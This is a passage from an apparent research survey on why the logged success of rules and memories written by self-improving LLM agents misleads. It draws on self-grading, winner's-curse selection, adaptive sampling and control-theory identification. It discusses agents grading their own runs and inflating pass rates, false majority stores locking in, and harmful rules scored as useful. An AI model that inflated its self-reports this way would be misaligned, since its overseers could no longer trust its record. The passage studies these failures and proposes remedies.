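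This is hard to do with real agents. The relevant history includes the whole store, which is free text, and after 50 runs probably no two streams have the same store. The analyst therefore needs a statistical model of how the store develops, and *Hypothetical Estimands in Clinical Trials* notes that such models get harder to build when the history has many parts. The formula also averages over many streams, but a developer usually has only one.

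### The agent grades its own runs

The problems described so far arise even when the log records outcomes correctly. When a model grades the runs instead of an outside grader, the recorded outcomes may also be wrong.

If the grader makes errors at the same rates with and without the rule, those errors usually make the effect look smaller than it is. When the grader passes a share $f$ of true failures and fails a share $g$ of true successes, the recorded difference in success rate is $(1-f-g)$ times the true difference. With $f$ at 20% and $g$ at 10%, a 5-point effect is recorded as 3.5 points.

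Grading errors are a worse problem if the rule changes how the grader errs. An agent that follows the test-suite rule fills its record with passing tests, which a model used as the grader may treat as proof that the patch works. Suppose the true pass rate is 60% with or without the rule, and the grader passes every patch that works. If it also passes 20% of failed patches without the rule and 50% with it, the logged pass rate is 68% without the rule and 80% with it, a 12-point gain even though the true rate didn't change. Showing the rule at random would not remove this error, because the rule does affect the recorded outcome. Only a grader that doesn't depend on the agent's own account can fix it.

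The agent's earlier answers can also become the standard for its later ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, had models repeatedly answer a question about a made-up company. At each of 150 steps, the program gave the model eight randomly chosen records from a store and saved its answer as a new record. Nine of the ten starting records contained a false figure. Of 220 runs across five models, 173 ended with a mostly false store, 39 with a mostly true one and 8 in between, so the average described almost none of them.

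Chen and colleagues then tried a consistency check, which admitted new records that agreed with the majority. When most records were already false, the check kept out corrections, and the stores of all five models ended up 99.3% false. An agent that judged its answers by agreement with such a store would record near-perfect performance. These stores held facts rather than rules, and the outcomes depended heavily on random retrieval. With similarity search instead, the share of runs that ended mostly false changed by as much as 50 percentage points.

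Their experiment also shows why a log can contain less information than its length suggests. When runs of different models shared a random seed, they tended to end the same way, so 45 runs carried about as much information as 12 independent ones. Runs in one agent's stream share a store, so a standard error that treats them as independent is likely to be too small.

### Every rule in a successful run gets the credit

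An agent usually sees several rules at once, and the log records one outcome for all of them. Some systems score each rule by that shared outcome. In Simsek's simulation, a memory with a true usefulness of 0.90 always appeared with one whose true usefulness was 0.05. After 10,000 runs, both had a score of about 0.49. When the useful memory appeared alone in 10% of runs, the scores barely differed, and they became clearly different only when it appeared alone in about 30%.

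Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, work out what such scores measure. Let $\mu$ be the average outcome of the runs in which the agent retrieves a memory. Let $v^1$ and $v^0$ be the averages if the program always inserted the memory or always withheld it, over the same tasks and with the other memories unchanged. The memory's effect is $\theta = v^1 - v^0$, and $a = \mu - v^1$ is the bias from when and with what the agent retrieves it. If the score $\hat{Q}$ is the average outcome over $n$ independent retrievals, each with variance $\sigma^2$, its expected squared error as an estimate of the effect is

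$$E[(\hat{Q} - \theta)^2] = (v^0 + a)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

More retrievals shrink only the last term. A developer who knows the pass rate without the memory can subtract $v^0$, but $a$ remains.

Yang and colleagues call the worst case the memory-reward trap. A memory is in the trap if it has no effect or a harmful one ($\theta \le 0$) but its score is above the baseline ($\mu > v^0$). For example, suppose a rule lowers the pass rate by 5 points on both the easy and hard tasks above, and retrieval shows it in 80% of easy runs and 20% of hard ones. Its score is 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 35 = 75%, while the agent would pass 65% of all tasks without it. A system that favors high scores will keep showing this rule and tend to drop the helpful rule from the start of the section, which has a score of 55%.

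Trying neglected memories more often doesn't necessarily help. Yang and colleagues added noisy entries to a memory pool, so that they made up 10% of it, and gave rarely used memories a standard exploration bonus. With the bonus, the noisy entries received an average of 7.2 undeserved score increases, up from 3.7, because they appeared in more successful runs. The success rate went from 79.2% to 78.4%, a change too small to interpret without a margin of error. RoMeRL limits the damage by keeping at most four memories per task, which cut the undeserved increases to 2.4. It still credits every retrieved memory with the outcome of the run, and the paper says it doesn't fully resolve the question of cause.

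Feedback between scores and retrieval isn't always harmful. Simsek let the scores influence retrieval in a simulation where all tasks were equally difficult, and the scores still ranked the memories well, with a correlation of about 0.90. The error comes from what the scores measure, and feedback can then reinforce it.

In *Spatial Memory Agent*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) use this kind of score for lessons about spatial questions, such as whether a banana would fit above a microwave. The agent normally sees three lessons per question, and each one gets the full reward if the answer is right. A lesson's score starts at 0.5 and moves toward its average reward. Zhang and colleagues say in an appendix that the score does not provide "causal attribution", because one can't tell from a shared outcome what each lesson contributed.

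They nevertheless present the score in their main text as a useful sign of reliability, since accuracy rose from 19.3% on questions whose lessons had the lowest scores to 97.3% on those whose lessons had the highest. They add that differences between benchmarks may explain part of this rise, and their results suggest it could be a large part. With no lessons, the same model got 85.7% on one of the five benchmarks and 41.6% on another. A lesson that had no effect would therefore score about 0.86 on the first and 0.42 on the second, and accuracy on the questions it appeared with would differ by the same amount.

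The full system raised average accuracy on held-out questions from 63.3% to 69.8%, so the lessons probably help as a group. But this 6.5-point gain is for the whole memory, so it gives little information about which lessons produced it. It is also far smaller than the 78-point spread between the lowest and highest scores.

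## How does chance get written into rules and kept there?

An agent can pass or fail a run by luck, and that luck can affect later runs in two ways. The writer may turn a single outcome into a rule, or a program may score many rules and keep the highest scorers, some of which did well only by chance.

### Lessons from a single unlucky run

In October 2026, Nakayashiki tested how the writer responds to chance outcomes, following a plan published beforehand. The experiment used 256 made-up situations, each with a recurring job, such as exporting data or sending invoices, and two tools that could do it. A log showed each tool's record over its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%, and both cost the same. The gap was wide enough that one more outcome could not make the worse tool the better choice.

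Nakayashiki scripted the agent's previous run, including which tool it used, and assigned that run either a success or a temporary error. A model then wrote a lesson from the run using ReasoningBank's instructions, which differ for successes and failures. A fresh session of the same model received the log, the previous result and one memory item, and named the tool it would call first in the next run. The experiment collected 90,084 answers from eleven models.

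The table shows how often the models named the worse tool when the previous run had used the better one, averaged over the 11 models.

| Memory item | Better tool had just failed | Better tool had just succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson written from the failure | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Lesson written from a success | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Irrelevant note | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Bare order to use the worse tool | 17.6% | 15.0% |

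A failure might make a model switch tools even without a lesson. Nakayashiki therefore used a difference in differences, which takes the change between success and failure when the model has the matching lesson and subtracts the same change when it has the irrelevant note:

$$(11.6 - 0.1) - (0.4 - 0.1) = 11.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

The 95% interval runs from 9.7 to 12.6. The lesson gave the model no new evidence about the tools, and it had almost no influence when the model read it after a success. But the experiment had no memory item that recorded the failure without giving advice, so some of the effect could come from reading about the failure twice.

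Some of the switching may also have been reasonable. The effect was 4.2 points in the half of the situations where the log stated that failures were independent one-off events, and 18.1 points in the other half, where a model could suspect that the tool was still broken. But models with the irrelevant note almost never acted on that suspicion, so the switching still depended on the lesson.

Lucky successes had no comparable effect. After the worse tool happened to succeed, models named it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson from that success and 0.3% of the time with the irrelevant note. The estimated effect was 0.2 points (interval −0.1 to 0.5). Nakayashiki suggests that ReasoningBank's failure instruction may explain the contrast, because it has the writer work out why the run failed, which implies that the agent did something wrong. However, the scripts also differed in that the agent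 gave a reason for choosing the better tool but not the worse one.

### Changing the writing instruction

Nakayashiki tried two revisions. One added a note telling the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. The other used the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, and let the writer say that nothing needed to change. The table shows how often the six models with a clear effect named the worse tool after the better one failed by chance.

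| Model | Original instruction | With added note | Neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Average of all 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 always chose the better tool, with either the original lessons or the irrelevant note. In one lesson, Opus 5.5 attributed the failure to "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". The effects were small for Claude Haiku 5.5 (4.7 points) and GPT-6 Luna (3.1 points).

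The neutral instruction worked better on average, but it did little for Mistral Large 4. It also combined neutral wording with the option to change nothing, so we can't tell which of the two helped. Every failure in the experiment was meaningless by design, so Nakayashiki did not test whether a writer allowed to change nothing would also ignore a tool that has really broken.

In some cases the lesson was sensible and the model misapplied it. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if one backup tool fails, the agent should try the other in the same run. In the next session, the model used this advice to pick its first tool for a new run, even though failures were independent according to the log. Stating in the rule that it applies only to the run in which the error occurred might prevent this.

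The experiment covers one lesson that a model reads once, and no model ran a tool. It therefore doesn't show how often real agents face such choices or whether later lessons would correct the mistake. Real agents rarely have a log of hundreds of runs for each option, so a bad lesson could well influence them more than it did here.

### When the writer can't tell what went wrong

A failure can lead to a bad rule even when luck played no part, because a pass or fail result doesn't show which step caused the failure. In one household task that Dixit and colleagues studied, the agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, although the correct task description was in its prompt at every attempt.

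In the memory-wipe rerun, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks with repetitive reflections on the first try. With memory, those two had taken it seven and eight attempts. Dixit and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the memory did harm, but a first attempt never has reflections to read, so wiping them can't have caused the first-try successes. The better evidence is that the original agent kept failing once it had reflections to read. Still, two tasks are very few, and regression to the mean may explain part of the difference.

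Dixit and colleagues then wrote a program that went through the record of each failure and listed the actions that got the response "Nothing happens" and the actions that the agent kept repeating. The writer received this list instead of having to work out what had failed. The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, but the agent solved only 3 of the 16 tasks, one more than it solved with no memory.

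The new prompt also restated the task, which may account for much of the rise. GPT-4o mini, another old model, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections without this help and solved two tasks. Forgetting the task may therefore depend on the model. Getting the cause wrong is a more general risk, because a model can name the right object and still misdiagnose the problem.

### Keeping the rule with the best score

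Suppose a program tests 20 rules that do nothing. For each rule, it runs the agent 50 times with the rule and 50 times without it, and the true pass rate is always 60%. The standard error of the difference between the two pass rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} = 0.098$$

or 9.8 points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best-looking rule will therefore appear to add about 1.87 × 9.8 = 18 points, even though it's useless. If all 20 rules share one control group of 50 runs, luck in that group affects them all equally, and the best rule appears to add about 13 points.

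This is the winner's curse, and more data reduces it slowly. Cutting the expected error from 18 points to 2 would take about 4,200 runs with each rule and 4,200 without it.

The problem remains when some rules really work. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model the true effects as varying around their average with standard deviation $s$. If the measurement errors are independent with standard deviation $e$, the share of the winner's measured lead over the average rule that is real is

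$$h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

With $s$ at 5 points and $e$ at 9.8, this share is 0.21. The best-scoring of 20 rules would appear to beat the average rule by 20.5 points, but its true advantage would be about 4 points.

Hu and Tang measured the same bias in models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model proposed four rewrites. The program scored them on a small fixed selection set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 separate questions. When the selection set had 16 questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on the separate questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

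When the starting instruction is already good, most of a loop's reported progress can be due to chance. Hu and Tang started a newer Qwen model from a competent instruction and again used 16 questions to select among instructions. In the four runs they had planned for each of two tasks, the reported gains averaged 12.5 and 14.1 points, while accuracy on separate questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

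Reusing the same questions can also protect a candidate that won by luck. Later candidates have to beat its inflated score, and they may not be as lucky on those questions. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their results are consistent with it, but they could not establish how many real improvements it blocks.

### When earlier scores decide which rules get more runs

A program may show a rule more often if the rule has done well so far, and drop it if it hasn't. This biases the average outcome recorded for each rule, even if all the tasks are equally hard.

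Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of passing with either of two rules, A and B. The program tries each rule once and gives a third run to the rule that did better, or to A if they tie. In 24% of cases A fails and B passes, so A never gets another run and its recorded pass rate stays at 0%. If A passes its first run, it always gets a second, which on average pulls its recorded rate back toward 60%. An unlucky first result is therefore less likely to be corrected by a later run than a lucky one. A formula derived for this setup in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) gives an expected recorded rate of 52.8% for A and 55.2% for B.

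The bias can also go the other way. If a developer tests a rule until its first pass and then stops, a true pass rate of 60% turns into an average recorded rate of 77%. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, cover both cases with one formula. If $\hat{\mu}$ is the recorded average for a given rule, $\mu$ its true average and $N$ the number of runs it gets, then

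$$E[\hat{\mu}] - \mu = -\frac{\text{Cov}(\hat{\mu}, N)}{E[N]}$$

A rule's average result is too low when good results lead to more runs (positive covariance) and too high when they end the test early (negative covariance). Picking the rule with the best average afterwards adds an upward bias, known as the winner's curse.

Within one store, the program tends to underrate the rules it drops and may overrate the ones it ranks highest. It can drop a good rule after two unlucky runs, before it collects the data that would have corrected the rule's score.

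### Testing the winner again

The simplest way to correct for a lucky score is to retest the winning rule on tasks that weren't used to choose it. The best of the 20 useless rules has an expected gain of zero in the new test, so retesting removes the bias. The result is still noisy, however, because with 50 runs in each group the standard error remains 9.8 points.

Hu and Tang tried this by scoring the first and the latest instruction on 64 unused questions. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, and it required about a tenth as much evaluation as the loop. That error is still larger than the five-point effect of our test-suite rule. Also, once the results have influenced which instruction the program keeps, the 64 questions are no longer a fresh test.

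Running both versions on the same tasks with the same random seeds reduces noise because differences in task difficulty cancel out. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) uses such paired tests for agents that edit their own weights. It measures the size of a test in steps, so an agent can try the first few steps of many tasks in the number of steps it would need to complete a few. This works well if the effect appears early in a run, but it wouldn't work for a rule about what to do before submitting.

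### Tests that stay valid when you stop early

Checking results as they come in and stopping as soon as a rule looks good makes a false positive more likely, because with an ordinary significance test every check is another opportunity for one. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys tests that avoid this problem, so a developer can check at any time and stop for any reason. The tests work like a game in which a gambler bets that the rule helps, at odds that would be fair if it were useless. If the rule is useless, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, so a large profit is evidence that the rule works.

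ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, uses such a test to decide whether an agent should keep an edit to its own prompt. The program runs the agent with and without the edit on the same problem and ignores ties. The gambler starts with wealth $W = 1$ and bets half of it each time:

- if only the edited agent passes, $W$ becomes $1.5W$
- if only the unedited agent passes, $W$ becomes $0.5W$

The program accepts the edit if $W$ reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, since $1.5^8 = 25.6$. If the edit is useless, wins and losses are equally likely and the expected value of $W$ stays at 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of $W$ ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many times the program checks.

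ZayxShawn compared the betting test with the common practice of keeping any edit that raises the score on a fixed set of problems. In runs of small Qwen models with no large improvement available, the common practice, using 40 problems, accepted an average of 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of these brought no benefit on a separate set of problems. The betting test accepted fewer than one edit per run.

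The 5% limit applies to each edit separately, so an agent that proposes 200 useless edits could still accept up to ten of them on average. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) deals with this by giving each new edit a smaller share of a fixed error budget. For example, a program could allow 2.5% for the first edit, 1.25% for the second, and so on. The chance of accepting even one useless edit then stays below 5%, but later edits need much stronger evidence.

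The bigger problem for our purposes is that a test like this can miss small improvements. Suppose the test-suite rule raises the pass rate from 60% to 65%, and the two runs in each pair are independent. The rule then wins 26% of pairs and loses 21%, so it wins 55% of the pairs that aren't ties. If the gambler bets half the wealth each time, a rule has to win about 63% of those pairs for the wealth to grow in the long run. The program would have at most a 17% chance of ever accepting our rule, even with unlimited runs. If the gambler bet about a tenth of the wealth instead, the program would eventually accept the rule, but typically only after around 1,100 pairs of runs. The improvement to detect in ZayxShawn's main tests was much larger, at more than 50 points.

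Being stricter about which edits to accept doesn't necessarily produce a better agent, either. In an experiment with a plan fixed in advance, Hu and Tang compared keeping any edit that raises the score with three more cautious methods, including a standard paired significance test and a second test on held-back questions. None of the three did better over whole runs. On a question-classification task, the significance test ended 7.4 points behind keeping any edit that raised the score with one model, and 12.3 points behind with another. If most wrongly accepted edits do nothing, accepting them does little harm, whereas rejecting a good edit loses all the improvement it would have made. The case for caution is stronger when bad edits do real damage.

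### Testing a lesson before storing it

Tang and colleagues, who found that many lessons hurt on tasks that only look similar, built a test for that problem into the writing step. The writer has to state when a lesson applies, what the agent should do differently, what result to expect and how to check it. A program then compares the agent with and without the lesson on three sets of tasks and stores the lesson only if it meets all three conditions:

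- On 8 tasks where the lesson should help, the average score rises by at least 3 points.
- On 16 tasks chosen to expose overgeneralization, no more than 5% go wrong.
- On 16 tasks that the agent already solves, the average loss is no more than 1 point.

If a lesson helps but its failures fall in a recognizable kind of case, the program narrows the lesson's conditions once and tests it again.

In one experiment, the program stored 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected another 101 that improved results on the target tasks enough to qualify but failed on other tasks. When Tang and colleagues removed the tasks designed to expose overgeneralization, the share of stored lessons that were harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%, and the success rate on WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, fell from 39.8% to 37.4%. Having a model judge the lessons without testing them lowered the success rate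 to 36.7%.

The tests are probably better at catching lessons that are too broad than at catching lucky ones. If the agent passes 60% of the target tasks regardless of what it reads, and runs each task once with the lesson and once without, a useless lesson has about a 40% chance of showing the required gain. The other two sets make up for this by being very strict. With 16 tasks, a 5% limit allows no failures, so one unlucky run can also cause a good lesson to be rejected. Tang and colleagues prove a reliability guarantee, but for a stricter version that uses fresh tasks and compares confidence bounds with the thresholds, whereas the version described here compares only averages.

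### Linking rules to the runs behind them

An agent could also check a rule before using it, by looking at the run that produced it. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) first looked for the causes of 355 failures by agents with various kinds of memory, all on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A model acting as judge traced 52% of these failures to a memory item that the agent followed. Most often the item was wrong, but sometimes it was valid and the agent applied it in the wrong situation.

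The WikiTrace system links each rule to a summary of its source run and to the full record. The agent sees all the rules at the start of a task. Its prompt includes an instruction to open the source when a rule lacks detail, conflicts with another rule or comes from a failed run, and again whenever an action fails. In a crafting game, for example, one rule from a failed run wrongly excluded a procedure that another rule recommended. The agent opened the record of a successful run, saw that the procedure had worked, and used it.

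Lee and colleagues compared WikiTrace with an agent that had the same rules but no links, and with one that had no memory. The second column below covers only tasks that the agent solved in most of its original runs without memory. All figures are averages over eight sets of tasks.

| Agent | Average score | Failures on tasks usually solved without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with links to source runs | 90.2 | 4.5% |
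| The same rules without links | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% in new runs |

The 9.7% is ordinary variation between runs, since that agent had no memory to mislead it.

The 3.2-point advantage over the same rules without links may not all come from reading the source runs. WikiTrace's prompt also encourages the agent to question its rules. In the three text-based environments, WikiTrace scored 0.6 to 12.4 points higher than the agent without links even in runs where it never opened a source, and in those runs it reported using fewer rules. Testing a prompt that encourages the same doubt but provides no records would show how much the links contribute.

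Checking a rule against its source can show that the rule misdescribes what happened, as the reflections about a tomato and a microwave did, but judging whether a single failure was bad luck takes many comparable runs. Nakayashiki's models had a log of hundreds of such runs in their prompt, and several of them still followed the lesson and chose the worse tool.

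## What does control engineering say about learning from a system under feedback?

Control engineers faced this feedback problem decades before language models existed. They often need to know how a machine responds to its input while a controller adjusts that input based on the machine's output. A thermostat runs the heater hardest when a house is losing the most heat, so a log can show high heating and low temperatures together, even though heating warms the house.

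Engineers call the machine or process being controlled the plant. Closed-loop identification uses data collected while the controller is running to estimate how the plant responds to its input. A random disturbance that raises the output also changes the input that the controller sets next. The input is therefore correlated with the disturbances, and methods that assume they are unrelated can give wrong estimates.

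Disconnecting the controller would remove the correlation, but engineers often can't do that. *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10* (Enqvist) gives three reasons: the plant may be unstable on its own, stopping normal operation may cost too much, or the feedback may be an inherent part of the system. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) describes a laboratory plant in which a ball rolls along a tilting bar and, without a controller, quickly rolls off the end.

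Their survey, which became a journal article in 1977, notes "some confusion" about whether identification was possible under feedback, because some common methods fail. For example, correlating the input with the output can recover the controller instead of the plant. If retrieval applies a rule at 0.6 units of strength for every unit of error, a plot of errors against rule strength has a slope of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, regardless of the rule's effect on errors. Gustavsson and colleagues found that other methods work, but only under certain conditions.

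### One setting of the controller isn't enough

The standard example has one equation for the plant and one for the controller:

$$y(t) + a\,y(t-1) = b\,u(t-1) + e(t), \qquad u(t) = -f\,y(t)$$

For an agent, let $y(t)$ be the level of errors in run $t$, measured as a deviation from its average, and let $e(t)$ be random noise. Errors can carry over from one run to the next, for instance when the agent leaves a project in a mess, and $-a$ is the share that carries over without the rule. The next run applies the rule with strength $-u(t) = f\,y(t)$, where $f$ is how strongly errors trigger the rule and the minus sign reflects that a controller pushes against the error. Each unit of strength lowers the next run's errors by $b$. This reading of the equations is an inference from the similar shape of the two problems, not a published result about agents.

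Substituting the controller into the plant gives

$$y(t) = -(a + bf)\,y(t-1) + e(t)$$

We can therefore estimate only the sum $a + bf$ from the data. Suppose that $a = -0.8$, $b = 0.5$ and $f = 0.6$. The sum is $-0.8 + 0.3 = -0.5$, so half of any excess in errors carries over to the next run. With the same $f$, the sum is also $-0.5$ if $a = -0.5$ and $b = 0$, or if $a = -0.2$ and $b = -0.5$.

| | $a$ | $b$ | $a + 0.6b$ | $a + 0.2b$ |
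|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule helps | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Rule does nothing | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Rule does harm | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

With $f$ at 0.6, the three cases produce identical data, so even a million runs would not distinguish them. Knowing $f$ doesn't help either, as Gustavsson and colleagues point out. Knowing $a$ would help, because $b$ would then be the only unknown. A developer could estimate $a$ from runs before the agent wrote the rule, but only if nothing else has changed since.

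If the controller then uses a second setting, $f = 0.2$, the new data give $a + 0.2b = -0.7$. Subtracting this from $a + 0.6b = -0.5$ leaves $0.4b = 0.2$, so $b = 0.5$ and $a = -0.8$. *System Identification, Lecture 8* (Pelckmans, 2010) shows more generally that this example has a unique solution if and only if the two settings differ.

In practice the two settings have to differ by a lot, because the calculation divides by the gap between them. Under this model, getting a standard error of 0.1 for $b$ takes roughly 800 runs at each setting when the settings are 0.6 and 0.2, and about 14,500 at each when they are 0.6 and 0.5.

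The calculation also assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same when the setting changes. Suppose the rule does nothing, and a developer lowers $f$ in the same week that the agent moves to a more complicated project, where 70% of errors carry over instead of 50%. The two sums are again −0.5 and −0.7, and the useless rule appears to have an effect of 0.5. Switching the setting many times, in random order, makes such a coincidence unlikely.

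### A delay can help, if the model is right

A controller that reacts late can also separate $a$ from $b$. If the rule responds to errors from one run earlier, so that $u(t) = -f\,y(t-1)$, the combined equation becomes

$$y(t) = -a\,y(t-1) - bf\,y(t-2) + e(t)$$

The two effects now have separate coefficients, 0.8 and −0.3 in our example. Dividing 0.3 by the known $f$ of 0.6 gives $b = 0.5$. A program that writes rules in the background some time after a run ends might create a delay like this.

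This works only if errors from two runs ago can't affect the current run except through the rule. If they can, some or all of the −0.3 may not come from the rule. Gustavsson and colleagues stress that for a fixed, noise-free linear controller, an analyst has to know before the experiment how far back the plant's memory reaches. The analyst can't determine this from the data afterwards, because a plant with a longer memory can produce exactly the same inputs and outputs.

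### How much variation is enough

The more dependable solution is to add a signal from outside the loop. Engineers describe how varied such a signal is by its order of persistent excitation. A signal $v$ is persistently exciting of order $m$ if the matrix

$$R_m = \lim_{N \to \infty} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} v_m(t)\,v_m(t)^{\mathsf T}, \qquad v_m(t) = \big(v(t-1), \ldots, v(t-m)\big)^{\mathsf T}$$

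is positive definite. In words, no fixed weighted sum of $m$ consecutive values is always zero. A higher order lets an analyst separate more effects at different delays.

When a program switches a rule on and off, the signal can be measured as the deviation of the rule's state from its average. If the rule is always on, the signal is always zero and nothing can be learned from it. If the rule strictly alternates between on and off, each value is the negative of the last, so the signal is persistently exciting only of order 1. Every run with the rule then follows a run without it, so the rule's effect on the current run can't be separated from a lingering effect of the previous one. Setting the rule by an independent coin flip before each run makes the signal persistently exciting of every order.

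Variation in the input alone is not enough to identify its effect. In the example with one setting, the rule's strength follows the errors, so it changes randomly from run to run and is persistently exciting of every order. This variation still doesn't identify $b$, because the strength never moves separately from the errors. Gustavsson and colleagues prove that, for a linear plant with a delay somewhere in the loop, the variation needed can come from outside signals, from switching between controllers, or from both. If there are as many independent outside signals as inputs, identification succeeds under any linear feedback.

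Feedback doesn't have to make the estimates less accurate, either. Gustavsson and colleagues compared two experiments that measured how a fully loaded supertanker's heading responded to its rudder. One lasted 78 minutes with no controller, and the other lasted 59 minutes with a controller running and an extra disturbance added to the rudder. The estimates and their accuracy were similar, but the heading varied only about a quarter as much in the controlled experiment.

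They also worked out the best experiment for a simple plant whose output variance must stay within a limit. Feedback holds the output as steady as possible, and a random disturbance then adds variation up to the limit. The corresponding advice for an agent would be to keep its normal retrieval running and add as much randomization as possible without causing more extra failures than the developer will accept. This analogy is loose because the engineers' limit is on variance, while a developer's is on the average number of failures.

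### Three ways to estimate the plant

Methods for closed-loop identification fall into three families (direct, indirect and joint input-output), which differ in what the analyst has to know. Forssell and Ljung (1999) show in *Closed-loop identification revisited* that most of these methods are different ways of writing the same model of the plant and its noise.

To compare them, add a recorded random signal $r(t)$ to the strength of the rule, which becomes $0.6\,y(t) + r(t)$. With the values of $a$ and $b$ from before, the errors follow

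$$y(t) = 0.5\,y(t-1) - 0.5\,r(t-1) + e(t)$$

**The direct method** fits a model from input to output as if there were no feedback. For an agent, the model predicts each run's errors from the previous run's errors and the strength of the rule. The analyst doesn't need to know anything about the controller, which can be complicated or change over time. But the model has to describe both the plant and the noise correctly.

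A wrong noise model can be costly. Suppose the rule does nothing, 80% of errors carry over, and the variance of $r$ is 0.6 times that of the errors. An analyst who leaves out the carry-over and regresses errors on the previous rule strength gets a slope of

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6^2 + 0.6} = 0.5$$

The useless rule appears to raise errors by 0.5 per unit of strength, as much as the helpful rule in our example lowers them. This happens because errors that were already high triggered the rule and then persisted. Including the previous run's errors in the model removes the bias. *Adaptive Control* (2024) states more generally that a wrong noise model biases the estimate of the plant even when the plant model has the right structure.

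Enqvist gives a formula for the size of this bias, $B$, at each frequency:

$$|B|^2 = \frac{\lambda_0}{\Phi_u} \cdot \frac{\Phi_u^e}{\Phi_u} \cdot |H_0 - H|^2$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the variance of the random shocks behind the noise, $\Phi_u$ is the power of the input, and $\Phi_u^e$ is the part of that power that comes from noise passing through the feedback. The last factor is the gap between the true noise model $H_0$ and the assumed one $H$. The bias is small if the noise is weak compared with the input, if little of the input comes from feedback, or if the noise model is accurate.

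**The indirect method** estimates how the output responds to the outside signal, without using the measured input, and then uses the controller's known law to calculate how the plant itself behaves. In our example, the analyst estimates two coefficients from $r$ and $y$ alone, and both are 0.5. The first is the share of the output that carries over with the rule in place, and the second is $b$. Adding back the part of the carry-over that the controller removed gives $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$, the share that carries over without the rule. An analyst who wrongly thought that $f$ was 0.4 would get 0.7.

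**The joint input-output method** measures how the input and the output each respond to the outside signal, then divides the output's response by the input's, so the analyst needn't know $f$. Suppose $r$ rises by one unit and stays there. Errors eventually fall by 1 unit, while the rule's strength rises by only 0.4 because fewer errors now trigger it. The ratio, −1/0.4 = −2.5, is the eventual change in errors if someone permanently held the rule's strength one unit higher.

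The −1 and the −2.5 are both correct, but they measure different effects. A developer who leaves the agent's retrieval as it is and gives the rule a constant boost should expect errors to fall by 1. The −2.5 is the effect the rule could have if retrieval no longer decreased as errors fell.

| Method | What the analyst must record or know | When it converges on the true plant |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Input and output | The data are informative and the model can describe both plant and noise |
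| Indirect | Outside signal, output and the controller's exact law | The system is linear and the outside signal is varied and independent of the noise |
| Joint, with a recorded outside signal | Outside signal, input and output | As for the indirect method, but the controller can be unknown |

The indirect and joint methods can estimate a linear plant consistently even if the noise model is too simple, but their estimates are usually noisier than the direct method's. In *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), from Linköping, students fit models to 10,000 measurements from a loop whose true behavior they can look up. According to the solutions, a model fit by the direct method without a noise model is far from the true behavior, and one with the right noise model is very close.

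A two-stage version of the joint method is also accurate on these data. It first estimates the part of the input that came from the outside signal and then uses only that part to predict the output. Economists call the same idea two-stage least squares.

A form of the joint method also exists for cases where the controller is unknown and nobody can add a measurable signal, for example because a human operator is in charge. *Identifiability of Linear Stochastic Systems Operating Under Linear Feedback* (Anderson and Gevers, 1982) analyzes this form, which relies on random variation in the controller's own behavior and requires the controller to be linear and stay the same over time. The direct method allows the controller to change over time.

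### What the remedies would look like for an agent

The closest counterpart to an outside signal is a random draw that decides whether a run includes the rule. The nearest published method is Behnam and Wang's Causal Memory Policy, which uses such draws for stored memories. It reserves part of the agent's context for randomly chosen memories and records the probability of each choice.

Their experiments also show that the random signal has to reach the agent. When they randomized which memories were in the store, 52.2% of the changes did not alter the retrieved text, because retrieval wouldn't have picked those memories anyway. On two benchmarks of long conversations, they could not measure the usefulness of 54% and 67% of the memories needed to answer the questions with ordinary retrieval.

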